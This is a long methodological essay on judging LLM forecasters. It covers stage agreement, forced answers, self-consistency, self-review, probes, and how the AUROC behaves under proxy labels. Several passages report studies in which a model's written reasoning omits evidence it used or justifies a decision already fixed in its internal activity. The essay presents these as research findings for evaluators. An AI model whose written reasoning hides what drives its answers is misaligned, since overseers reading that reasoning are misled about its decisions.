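| Forecast and later review by the same model | Share of forecasts that the review accepts | The model applies the same standards when writing and checking |

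None of the entries in the last column mentions accuracy. Agreement is evidence that an answer is right only if right answers agree across stages more often than wrong ones do. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

$$\text{odds after agreement} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Suppose a third of a model's first answers are right. If a later stage agrees with 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, the two stages agree on 50% of questions, and an answer they agree on has a 60% chance of being right. If the later stage agrees with 90% of both, the stages agree on 90% of questions, but an answer they agree on still has only a 33% chance of being right. A higher rate of agreement can therefore be weaker evidence that an answer is right, and the evaluator needs some questions with known answers to measure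 how strong the evidence is.

### Answers forced before the reasoning

In July 2026, Sarfati and colleagues at the forecasting company Eternis and the interpretability company Goodfire published the most detailed comparison of stages in a forecasting model. They asked the model open-ended questions, such as where the second leg of a football tie between Rangers and Club Brugge would take place, and included five news articles in most prompts.

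Eternis-Forecaster 32B was forced to answer the 302 test questions with its reasoning left blank. On 67% of them, its answer matched the one it gave most often under normal conditions. The match rate was 64% and 56% on two sets of questions drawn from Al Jazeera's news, which differ more from the model's training questions than the test questions do.

The two sets of confidences were even closer. Their rank correlation was 0.90 on the test questions, so both ranked the questions in nearly the same order from least to most confident, and neither set was systematically higher than the other. It is a little strange that the model changed its answer on a third of the questions but remained about as confident in the new answer as in the old one. Its confidence probably mostly reflects the question. Sarfati and colleagues came to a similar view, that stated confidence tracks how hard a question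 is and not whether reasoning would change the answer.

Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and ended on the same wrong answer 72% of the time. Because reasoning kept so many wrong answers, agreement between the forced and final answers was only weak evidence that they were right. Even if reasoning preserved every right answer, the ratio in the formula would be 1 / 0.72, or about 1.4. About a third of the forced answers were right, so agreement would raise the chance of being right from 33% to 41% at most.

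A different reading of the forced answer was much more informative. The model assigns a probability to every possible answer before it writes one, and Sarfati and colleagues split the questions into thirds by how widely it spread this probability over its candidates. Forced answers were right 54% of the time in the most concentrated third, 35% in the middle and 9% in the most spread-out third. A forecaster can therefore skip the reasoning on questions where the probability is concentrated. A classifier based on this signal saved 30% to 47% of the generated text with no measurable loss of accuracy. (Sarfati and colleagues describe reasoning as useful mainly in the middle third, but it added four points there and four points in the most spread-out third.)

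How early an answer settles depends on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared forced answers, internal activity and written reasoning in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions that mostly require recall, they could read the final answer from the model's internal activity long before the text revealed it. Stopping early cut the text by up to 80% at similar accuracy. On hard graduate-level science questions it cut the text by up to 30%, which suggests that more of the reasoning contributed to the answer. Early agreement is not a fault in itself, since a model gains nothing by deliberating over a fact it already knows. But it does mean that the length of the reasoning behind a forecast is not a reliable sign of how much thought went into the number.

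### Does the reasoning follow the evidence?

If written reasoning explains a forecast, removing an article that matters should change both the reasoning and the forecast. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on the smaller Eternis-Forecaster 8B by removing one article at a time from 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons. They averaged the stated probability over three runs per prompt. The probability moved by more than five percentage points in 460 comparisons, and in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning did not change.

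Two runs on the same prompt never produce identical text, so Sarfati and colleagues defined "did not change" by similarity. They measured how much the three original texts overlapped with one another in words and in sequences of characters. They counted the reasoning as unchanged if the texts written without the article were just as similar to the originals. The 23% is a rough figure. The measure can miss a real change in the argument, since replacing "likely" with "unlikely" barely affects word overlap. Some of the five-point moves may also be due to chance. If the probabilities from a single prompt have a standard deviation of six points, two averages of three runs will differ by more than five points about 30% of the time.

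Over all 1,303 comparisons, the rank correlation between the change in probability and the change in text was only 0.215. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, followed the forecasts much better. Its estimate had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the size of the change in the forecast and moved in the same direction in about 84% of cases. These figures also include a second experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one misleading article for each of 489 questions. The forecaster adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2% of the questions, mentioned the article but did not adopt its evidence on 14.7%, and adopted the evidence without mentioning it on 2.5%.

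The reasoning therefore reflected an added article much more clearly than a missing one. Part of this difference comes from the test itself, because a model cannot cite an article it never received. Users will learn more about which evidence matters by deleting articles and seeing how the probability changes than by reading the explanation.

Checking only whether an explanation supports its forecast is even less useful. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reports that nearly all the written rationales from the forecasting tournaments it covers align with their forecasts. Good and bad forecasts therefore pass this check at almost the same rate, so the ratio in the formula is close to 1.

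### Repeated samples

Language models choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Sarfati and colleagues ran the 8B model ten times on each of 296 questions at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, which produced 29,600 forecasts. They define self-consistency as the share of a question's ten runs at a given temperature that give the most common answer. Self-consistency fell from 66% at the lowest temperature to 30% at the highest.

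Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of 37% up to a temperature of roughly 1.6, and mean confidence stayed near 50%. Beyond 1.6, the model began to produce malformed answers, and accuracy dropped to 33%. An evaluator could therefore make the model look much more consistent by lowering the temperature, without making its typical answer any more accurate. The model's confidence also did not reflect how often its answers disagreed.

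At a fixed temperature, a model may still be right more often on questions where its samples agree, as the results for forced answers suggest. But a self-consistency of 66% means little unless the temperature is reported with it.

Samples from one prompt also share all their evidence. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, used a more demanding kind of repetition, running a forecasting system five times with separate web searches each time. On one example question, all five runs started at 50% and then diverged as their searches found different evidence, with a standard deviation of 0.20. This spread includes chance differences in both the search results and the wording.

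Murphy's system can also keep a running summary of its evidence and current probability. On prediction-market questions, the summary cut the typical standard deviation between runs from 0.094 to 0.030 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.105 to 0.032 for Gemini 3 Flash, and both models forecast more accurately with it. For GPT-5.4, the standard deviation rose slightly and accuracy did not improve. It is hard to say why consistency and accuracy went together here. The runs all saw the current market price, so the summary may have kept their forecasts closer to that price. Murphy also suggests that the summary may have led to better searches.

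Drawing more samples does not expose an error that the model repeats in sample after sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that such errors were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones, and that all four of the error-detection methods it covers had clear trouble detecting them. Detection improved when the method also used a second model.

### Written confidence and internal activity

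As the first section reported, the 8B model's written probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well as a probe's estimates did, but their ECE was about double (0.093 against 0.044). Almost all of the error in the written probabilities was overconfidence in those above 50%. Answers given a probability of 93% were right 70% of the time, and those given 75% were right 44% of the time.

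The gap was wider for two general-purpose models. The ECE fell from 0.287 to 0.054 for GLM-4.7-Flash and from 0.255 to 0.102 for GLM-4.5-Air. Sarfati and colleagues trained the probe on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, so it could learn the correct scale from outcomes, while the written probabilities had no such correction. The drop in ECE therefore doesn't show by itself that the overconfidence is, as they describe it, a failure of self-report more than of self-knowledge. For the 8B forecaster, whose two AUROCs are nearly equal, rescaling the written probabilities so that "0.93" becomes 70% might close much of the gap.

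One of their own experiments supports this reading. On mathematics problems, they compared a probe with written confidence that they had corrected using isotonic regression, the bin-free method from the first section. For a model trained to state calibrated confidence, the corrected written confidence had a better ECE than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143. The probe still ranked right answers above wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative. The evidence that the internal activity contained extra information in that case is therefore the probe's ranking, not its calibration.

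### Restarting partway through

Agreement between stages predicts correctness in at least one well-tested case. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after 75% of its length and let the model finish again from there. They call an answer prefix-consistent if the model reaches it both times. They tested five models on four sets of mathematics and science problems, and right answers recurred more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations.

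The gap was often large. On a set of olympiad-level science problems, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 66.0% of its right answers and 22.3% of its wrong ones, so the ratio in the formula is about 3. If a model with these rates were right a third of the time, a reproduced answer would have a 60% chance of being right and a changed answer would have an 18% chance. The weakest result came from Nemotron2-9B, which reproduced 45.0% of its right answers and 37.5% of its wrong ones on the same problems.

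Iwase and colleagues also measured how well prefix consistency ranks correct attempts above incorrect ones at the same problem. Its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.80, and it beat the competing signals in 15 of the 20 combinations. These AUROCs use the known correct answers as labels. An AUROC that uses another stage's verdict as its label measures how well a signal predicts that verdict instead of correctness.

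The signal can improve a vote among many attempts. An ordinary majority vote between two possible answers fails if the right one comes up less than half the time. If each attempt votes only when its restart reproduces the answer, the right answer gets votes in proportion to $\pi r_C$ and the wrong one in proportion to $(1-\pi)r_W$. Here $\pi$ is the share of attempts that are right, and $r_C$ and $r_W$ are the rates at which right and wrong answers come back. With enough attempts the right answer wins if

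$$\pi > \frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}$$

With 66.0% and 22.3%, that threshold is 25% instead of 50%.

Restarting the reasoning partway through may be a less reliable check on forecasts than on mathematics problems. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to find its answer, so sound arguments reach the same answer while mistaken ones reach different answers. But the news available in October may strongly suggest something that does not happen in December, and every restart would use the same news. The result also depends on where the reasoning is cut. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning typically shifts from tentative guesses to a stable answer, often in a single step, and that the text after this shift does not change the answer's probability. A restart after the shift would tend to return the original answer, whether it was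 right or wrong.

### How much should a forecast change?

Under probability theory, nobody should be able to predict from a model's first probability alone whether its final one will be higher or lower. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If a model's 60% forecasts usually rise to 80% by the time it finishes reasoning, it should have answered 80% at the start. The two probabilities don't have to match, since perfect agreement would mean that the reasoning had no effect.

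He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned it into a measure. They plot the change in each forecast against its starting value $b$ and fit a straight line:

$$b_{\text{final}} - b_{\text{first}} = M\, b_{\text{first}} + c$$

The slope $M$ is the score. A positive slope means that high forecasts tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, so the model's initial forecasts become more extreme. For example, suppose four forecasts go from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.1, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.9. The stages agree closely, with a mean absolute difference of 0.075 and an unchanged order. But $M$ is 0.35, because every forecast moved further from 0.5.

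He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, debates about values and decisions on scientific papers. With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. The average on forecasting questions was only 0.037, but that is per step of reasoning and can add up over a long text. Set-ups with scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores.

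The models are now old, and the probabilities came from a second model that judged how confident each step sounded. Random errors in judging the starting value would push the slope down, so they are more likely to hide this tendency than create it. A judge that mistakes more assertive writing for more confidence could push the slope up. A score of zero doesn't guarantee good forecasts, since a model that never changes its forecast also scores zero.

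### Review by the same model

A later review looks more like an independent check than any other stage does, and many automated systems rely on one. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked whether models apply concepts the same way when they produce something and when they evaluate it. They had a model write something with a certain property and then asked the same model, in a separate prompt, whether the result had that property. In one test, the model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then solve its own version. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line on a football pitch and listed its attributes, then denied that the example had all of them.

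The full set has twelve such tests. Mancoridis and Hitzig ran them on ten models and 491 concepts, for 3,951 test cases in total. Since guessing produces more agreement on a yes-no question than on one with five options, they rescaled the results:

$$\text{adjusted agreement} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

For example, 80% agreement on a yes-no test becomes 0.6. The scores varied widely between models, and accuracy on the original benchmark questions did not explain the differences.

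More self-consistent models were more likely to reproduce clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after adjusting for the models' scores on a medical exam. In the fitted equation, a 0.2 increase in adjusted agreement was associated with about 25% higher odds of a mistake. The p-value was 0.036 after accounting for clustering by model and concept.

The link between consistency and mistakes held only across models. Within a single model, there were no more mistakes on the concepts it applied most consistently than on the others (p = 0.66). The evidence therefore comes mostly from differences between ten models, which also differ in many other ways, even though the analysis covers 440 pairs of models and concepts. Leaving out one of the twelve tests, in which a model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it, also weakened the link substantially. A model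 that approves of nearly everything would score well on many of these tests without applying any concept consistently, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they did not fully separate this tendency from real consistency. The result is good evidence that a model can agree with itself and still make serious errors, but much weaker evidence that self-agreement causes them.

### Why wrong answers agree

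The stages often share the same evidence. Sarfati and colleagues found that the 8B model was right 86% to 94% of the time when an article in its prompt contained the answer, and 26% to 33% of the time otherwise. If the articles discuss a plausible wrong candidate and never mention the right one, the model is likely to choose the wrong one in the forced answer, the reasoned answer and any review based on the same articles. The remedy is to change the evidence between stages, either by giving each run its own search, as Murphy did, or by removing articles one at a time.

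Even when the stages of a forecast search separately, they still share a model. Using a second model may not make them independent, because models tend to find the same questions hard. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer particular questions. On factual topics, the models mostly agreed on which questions were harder and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. A model's confidence matched other models' performance about as well as its own. Similar training data is a likely cause, although some questions may look hard to everyone. Models also share errors, which limits what a second model can add. Song Tae-Eun cites an analysis of over 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

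In a later stage, a model may also stick to an earlier answer that it can see. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models tend to do this when they treat the visible answer as their own. When the prompt attributed the answer to another model, the tendency disappeared, and the models changed answers 33.2% of the time with the earlier answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a related blind spot, in which models correct their own errors less often than identical errors from an outside source. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4% on its measure, where zero would mean that a model corrects both equally often.

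A model can reach a decision before it writes the reasoning for it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models deciding whether to call a software tool. The researchers could often read the decision from the model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity, the decision flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning often justified the new decision, and reasoning of this kind will agree with the final answer whatever the answer is.

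Evidence is mixed on whether a model reviews its work better in a fresh session, without the earlier conversation. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of Claude Opus 4.6's work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and had the same model look for them. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were real. A fresh session scored 28.6%, significantly better than the 21.7% for a second review in the original session. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which is not significantly worse than the fresh session. The study is small, and Song excluded one set of reviews because its records were unreliable.

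A follow-up by the same author, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), added models from OpenAI and Google as reviewers. One fresh review by Claude plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, against 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from the second reviewer being better at finding errors, rather than from combining different models. The experiment covers code and documents, and a forecast is harder to review because it can be wrong without containing an identifiable mistake. Even when mistakes were planted, a single fresh review by Claude found only 27% of them, so a review that finds nothing wrong is weak evidence that there are no errors. Planting errors in forecasts, such as a false base rate or a misread deadline, would let an evaluator measure how often a particular reviewer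 misses them.

It also helps to keep the stages separate, so that each can be scored once outcomes are known. The system in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) first produces a base probability and then adjusts it for individual factors, so an evaluator can see whether an error came from the starting point or from the adjustments. The recorded steps also show that, for questions about whether a share price will end up in a certain range, 91.8% of the forecasts got their base probability from the same kind of formula. It assumes that the price follows a standard bell-shaped or similar distribution, usually with no upward or downward trend. The runs differed in where they got their data. Comparing their answers would show how much the choice of data matters, but it would not reveal the error that most of the runs would share if the price does have a trend.

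## What does an AUROC mean when there is no ground truth?

An AUROC compares the scores of cases labelled yes with the scores of cases labelled no, so it can't be computed without labels. The label for a resolved question is its outcome, but for a question about 2040 an evaluator has to use a proxy label, which might come from a later stage of the same forecast, a second model acting as a judge, or a vote among several models. The calculation is the same with proxy labels and the result still falls between 0 and 1, but what it measures depends on where the labels came from.

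| Source of the labels | What a high AUROC means |
|---|---|
| Outcomes | Events that happened tended to get higher forecasts than events that didn't |
| A later stage of the same forecast | The early probabilities predict the model's own later verdict |
| A second model or judge | The forecaster tends to rank the judge's yeses above its noes |
| A majority vote | The forecaster tends to side with the group |

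Only an AUROC against outcomes measures accuracy directly, as do the AUROCs of about 0.76 that Sarfati and colleagues reported. An AUROC against a model judge's labels comes close if the judge reads the news after a question closes and applies the resolution rules, because it is then recording the outcome, with occasional mistakes. A judge that reads the forecaster's own articles before the event is making a second forecast, so agreement with it doesn't measure accuracy directly.

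### A perfect score on the six forecasts

Suppose the model from the first section reviews its six forecasts and gives a verdict of yes on the top three and no on the rest.

| Forecast | Later verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | no |
| 0.8 | yes | yes |
| 0.7 | yes | no |
| 0.6 | no | no |
| 0.4 | no | yes |
| 0.2 | no | no |

Three yeses and three noes make nine pairs. In all nine, the case with the yes verdict has the higher forecast, so the AUROC between the stages is 1.0. Against outcomes, the AUROC is still 0.5. The verdicts have no predictive value either, since one of the three yeses happened and so did one of the three noes. The 1.0 only means that the verdicts split the forecasts at a threshold between 0.6 and 0.7. Any threshold with cases on both sides would give the same result, whatever the forecasts were.

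Using these verdicts to compare forecasters is even worse, because it can put them in the wrong order. A clairvoyant would give 1 to the two events that happened and 0 to the other four. Measured against the verdicts, the clairvoyant would get two of the nine pairs right, get two wrong and tie on five, for an AUROC of 0.5. That is lower than the score of a forecaster with no ability to rank these events.

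(Six cases are too few to establish anything about a real model. A random ranking would match three yeses and three noes perfectly one time in twenty. But the same pattern over 6,000 forecasts would give the same two scores.)

### Labels that are wrong at random

Proxy labels aren't always this misleading. Suppose a judge makes mistakes that are unrelated to the forecasts. Let $A$ be the AUROC against outcomes. Let $a$ be the share of cases labelled yes in which the event really happens, and $b$ the same share for cases labelled no. Now pick one case at random from each group.

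| Case labelled yes | Case labelled no | Probability | Chance that the case labelled yes scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| happens | doesn't happen | $a(1-b)$ | $A$ |
| doesn't happen | happens | $(1-a)b$ | $1-A$ |
| happens | happens | $ab$ | $\tfrac12$ |
| doesn't happen | doesn't happen | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | $\tfrac12$ |

In the last two rows both cases are of the same kind, so neither is more likely to have the higher score. (Ties count as half throughout.) Multiplying the last two columns, adding up the rows and subtracting one half from the total leaves

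$$A_{\text{proxy}} - \tfrac12 = (a-b)\left(A - \tfrac12\right)$$

With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.3$, a true AUROC of 0.9 appears as 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

The result comes from research on training with faulty labels. In *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015), Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues proved it in terms of the two error shares, $1-a$ and $b$. In *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019), Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama derived a more general version that reduces to the formula above.

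Both papers treat it optimistically because their goal is to find the best ranking. As long as $a$ is larger than $b$, random errors shrink every AUROC's distance from 0.5 by the same factor, so the better of two forecasters still scores higher. But random errors can make a calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated. If a judge gets 10% of cases wrong in each direction, it will answer yes for only 82% of the events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster puts at 90%, and for 18% of those the forecaster puts at 10%, so the forecaster will look overconfident at both ends.

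Random errors also take away one of the AUROC's advantages. Against outcomes, a perfect ranking scores 1 at any base rate, which is partly why Pacchiardi and colleagues consider the AUROC suitable for comparing tools that predict the mistakes of different language models, even if some of the models are more accurate than others. Against a judge's labels, the score of a perfect ranking does depend on the base rate. Suppose the judge misses a share $m$ of the events that happen and wrongly says yes to a share $f$ of those that don't, and let $\pi$ be the base rate. Then

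$$a = \frac{(1-m)\pi}{(1-m)\pi + f(1-\pi)}, \qquad b = \frac{m\pi}{m\pi + (1-f)(1-\pi)}$$

Here is what happens to a true AUROC of 0.9 when the judge gets 10% wrong in each direction.

| Base rate | $a$ | $b$ | AUROC against the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.63 |

The quality of the forecaster and the judge is the same in all three rows. But at a base rate of 5%, most of the judge's yeses are false positives, which lower the forecaster's measured AUROC.

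Using the formula to recover the true AUROC requires some known outcomes because, as Menon and colleagues note, the error rates generally can't be estimated from the faulty labels alone. Suppose we have 50 resolved questions from each label group, and they give $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.3$. The 95% interval for $a - b$ then runs from about 0.33 to 0.67, so an observed AUROC of 0.7 could correspond to a true AUROC anywhere from 0.80 to above 1, the maximum possible value. Scoring the forecasts directly on those same 100 outcomes would give a much tighter interval, roughly 0.84 to 0.96 if the true value is 0.9. The formula is therefore a poor way to correct a score. It is more useful for showing how far random errors can move a score, and for testing whether the errors are random.

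### Labels that share the model's errors

The derivation requires a case's score to be independent of the judge's label, given the true outcome. That is, among events that happen, those the judge labels yes must have the same distribution of forecasts as those it labels no, and the same must hold among events that don't happen.

The six forecasts break this rule. Of the two events that happened, the review accepted the one forecast at 0.8 and rejected the one at 0.4. Of the four that didn't happen, it accepted those at 0.9 and 0.7 and rejected those at 0.6 and 0.2. With $a$ and $b$ both equal to one third, the formula predicts an AUROC of 0.5 between the stages, but the observed value is 1.0.

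Since a true AUROC can't be higher than 1, the proxy AUROC can't be higher than $(1 + a - b)/2$ if the errors are independent. For $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.3$, the ceiling is 0.75. If a forecaster gets 0.85 against such a judge, and the samples are large enough to rule out luck, some of their agreement comes from something other than the truth.

Even without a shared model, a judge who errs mainly on close calls will also push the score above the formula's prediction, because swapping the labels of two events near 50% barely changes a ranking's score. Such errors are fairly benign. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan proved that, for a broad class of errors that vary from case to case, a method that finds the best ranking for the faulty labels also finds the best one for the true labels, given enough data. The six verdicts fall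 outside any such class, because the best ranking for them is the model's own and the clairvoyant scores 0.5.

A shared model is the more worrying explanation when both stages come from the same system, for the reasons given in the previous section. The closest published example is about question answering, not forecasting, but it has the same design as a pipeline scored against its own later stage. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Separately, each model was shown its answer again and chose whether to give it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know" instead. Kumaran didn't tell the models about this decision before they rated their confidence. Kumaran then computed two AUROCs from the same ratings, one for predicting the later decision and one for predicting whether the answer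 was right.

The ratings predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness, with an AUROC that was higher by 0.16 on average over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. This is surprising because, under independent errors, the formula gives a lower AUROC for the decision than for correctness. For example, a hypothetical model with figures in the range Kumaran reports for models without written reasoning might be right 60% of the time, withhold 20% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and have an AUROC of 0.65 for correctness. Then $a$ is 0.67, $b$ is 0.43, and the formula gives an AUROC of 0.54 for the decision, whereas adding the average gap of 0.16 to 0.65 gives 0.81.

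The gap has two possible explanations. The model may withhold any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold, as in the six forecasts. The AUROC against the decision would then be high even if the confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. Or the confidence may also reflect a tendency, unrelated to correctness, to stand by an answer. Kumaran argues for the second explanation. In the models without written reasoning, he removed the part of the confidence that the probabilities of the answer options could account for, since these were the best available predictor of correctness. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness (0.49). His argument assumes that the option probabilities capture nearly all of the model's evidence, which is hard to verify. Which explanation is right hardly matters for interpreting a score, because the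 AUROC against the later decision was well above the AUROC against the truth in either case.

The same goes for scores based on a model's internal activity. In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran's probe predicted the model's decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, before the model had been asked to make it. A similar probe for correctness reached about 0.66. Someone who read only that internal activity gives an AUROC of 0.94 could easily think the probe detects lies.

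### Votes that include the forecaster

Like a review by the same model, a majority vote is often not independent of the forecaster, because the forecaster is one of the voters. Suppose five models answer yes or no by flipping coins, and the majority answer becomes the label. Each model matches the label whenever at least two of the other four agree with it, which happens 11 times in 16. Its AUROC against the vote is therefore 0.69, although it would be 0.5 against outcomes. With three models, the AUROC against the vote would be 0.75. Leaving the forecaster out of the vote lowers both figures to 0.5.

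Leaving it out doesn't help if the models share errors, and you can't tell from the vote whether they do. Agreement can still be a useful score if the labels come from elsewhere. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether one variable directly causes another, and checked the answers against published causal diagrams. Confidence based on agreement across five prompts, or across models, had better average calibration and discrimination than the confidence the models wrote down, but the advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If Kumar and colleagues had taken the labels from the majority answer instead of the diagrams, every majority answer would have been right by definition.

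### A verdict in place of a probability

Evaluators can also distort an AUROC by discarding information in the score, usually by using a model's yes-or-no answer when its probability was available. If we convert each of the six forecasts to yes above 50% and no below it, their AUROC against outcomes drops from 0.5 to 0.375.

*Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) measured this on mathematics problems. Three small models solved each problem and then judged whether their own solution was correct. Each judgment took two forms, the yes or no answer and the probability the model gave to "yes" just before answering. The known answers served as the labels.

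| Model | Grade-school problems, verdict | Same, probability | Competition problems, verdict | Same, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.703 | 0.848 | 0.602 | 0.822 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.582 | 0.873 | 0.614 | 0.848 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.545 | 0.697 | 0.522 | 0.696 |

Qwen2.5 seems barely able to spot its own mistakes on the grade-school problems when scored on its verdicts, but it is the best of the three when scored on its probabilities. The scores differ because a verdict has only two levels, so it can't separate a right solution from a wrong one that got the same verdict, and each such pair counts as half. The AUROC for verdicts is therefore the average of the share of right solutions the judge accepts and the share of wrong ones it rejects.

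The restart test from the previous section also produces a two-level score. Iwase and colleagues give its AUROC as one half plus half the difference between the rates at which right and wrong answers recur. On olympiad-level science problems, GPT-OSS-120B's right answers recurred 66.0% of the time and its wrong answers 22.3%, which gives an AUROC of 0.72. That is good for a two-level score, but it would be a little unfair to compare it with the AUROC of a finely graded probability.

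The same caution applies to a result from Moran and Whiting. Gemini 2.0 Flash was asked whether it could answer each of a set of legal questions, and its yes-or-no replies had an AUROC of 0.47. A simple classifier based on word lists got 0.79. Some of that gap may come from comparing a two-level score with a graded one, though probably not all of it. An AUROC of 0.47 means the model said yes slightly more often, if anything, on questions it got wrong than on those it got right.

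Even a properly graded AUROC may not measure what a user needs to know. Gulati and Wunder proved that, for a given error rate, it is equivalent to the share of errors caught, averaged over every possible amount of review, from checking nothing to checking everything. Most people can only check a few cases. On the grade-school problems, Qwen2.5's probability had a slightly higher AUROC than a probe of its internal activity, 0.873 against 0.858, a difference that could easily be chance. But if a person reviewed only the 5% of solutions that looked worst, they would see 40% of the errors using the probe and 31% using the probability.

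### Easy and hard tasks in one pool

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at an easy task and 100 at a hard one. It succeeds on 80% of the easy attempts and 20% of the hard ones, and it always states those probabilities. Within each task, every attempt gets the same forecast, so the forecasts can't separate successes from failures and the AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the attempts raises the AUROC to 0.80, because most successes come from the easy task and most failures from the hard one.

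Whether that counts as inflation depends on what the score is used for. The 0.80 is useful to someone choosing which task to delegate, but someone choosing among attempts at the same task should expect 0.5.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separates these abilities. Hathidara trained a small model to state, at every step of a long task, its probability of eventually succeeding. Pooled AUROC compares any step from a successful attempt with any step from a failed one. Between-task AUROC uses only each task's average confidence, and within-task AUROC compares only attempts at the same task. A fourth version also requires the two steps to be equally far into their attempts. Without that condition, a score based on the step count can do well, presumably because failed attempts run longer. Hathidara tested this with a baseline that used only the step number and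 the length of the model's output.

| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and length only | After training, with those two factored out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

In two of the three environments, the baseline beat the trained model without using the model's confidence. Training still added something, since the last column is well above 0.5. In later experiments with a live agent, most of the improvement came from recognizing which tasks the agent would fail. Distinguishing good from bad attempts at the same task was harder.

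The same problem arises in forecasting. Suppose a set mixes questions like "will this sitting government still be in office next week?" with questions like "will it call a snap election next week?" The first kind of event usually happens and the second usually doesn't, so a model can raise its AUROC just by giving the first kind higher probabilities. Iwase and colleagues avoided pooling by computing an AUROC for each problem separately and averaging over the problems with both right and wrong attempts. That doesn't work for a yes-no question, even if the model forecasts it many times, because all the runs share a single outcome. An evaluator can instead compare questions within a category, such as elections. For open-ended questions, an evaluator can compute a separate AUROC for each question, because different runs may name different answers.

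### Good calibration with a backwards ranking

When events are rare, other scores can look excellent even though the AUROC is poor. Suppose a forecaster estimates the probability that each of 1,000 banks will fail this year, and 30 do. The forecaster gives half of the banks 2% and the other half 4%, but 20 of the failures are in the 2% group and only 10 are in the 4% group.

With the usual ten bins, every forecast falls in the bin from 0 to 10%. The mean forecast in that bin is 3%, and 3% of the banks failed, so the ECE is zero. The Brier score of 0.029 is low, but giving every bank 3% would score the same to three decimal places. The AUROC is 0.41, so a regulator would have done better picking banks at random than inspecting the 4% group first.

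The same problem occurs in real data. *Aurora Hunter* (2026) forecasts in two stages whether the northern lights will be visible, and scores the result against what cameras recorded. At its test site in Tromsø, only 2.8% of hours had a visible aurora, so forecasting 2.8% every hour would give a Brier score of about 0.03. *Aurora Hunter* warns against taking a small Brier score there as evidence of calibration.

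### Intervals and trivial baselines

An AUROC should be reported with a confidence interval, just as a Brier score should, and the interval's width depends mostly on how many cases have the rarer label. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) used language models to rank 200 legal cases, split evenly between the two labels, by how likely they were to end in a finding of a violation. The best model, GPT-5.5, had an AUROC of 0.851, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 0.90. If only 10 of the 200 cases had been positive, the interval at the same AUROC would have been about 0.70 to 1.00, by a standard approximation.

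Cases that share an outcome make the true interval even wider. In Hathidara's data, all the steps of one attempt succeed or fail together, so the resampling for the live agent draws whole tasks. Similarly, if a forecaster updates its probability on a question every day for three months, those ninety forecasts count as one case.

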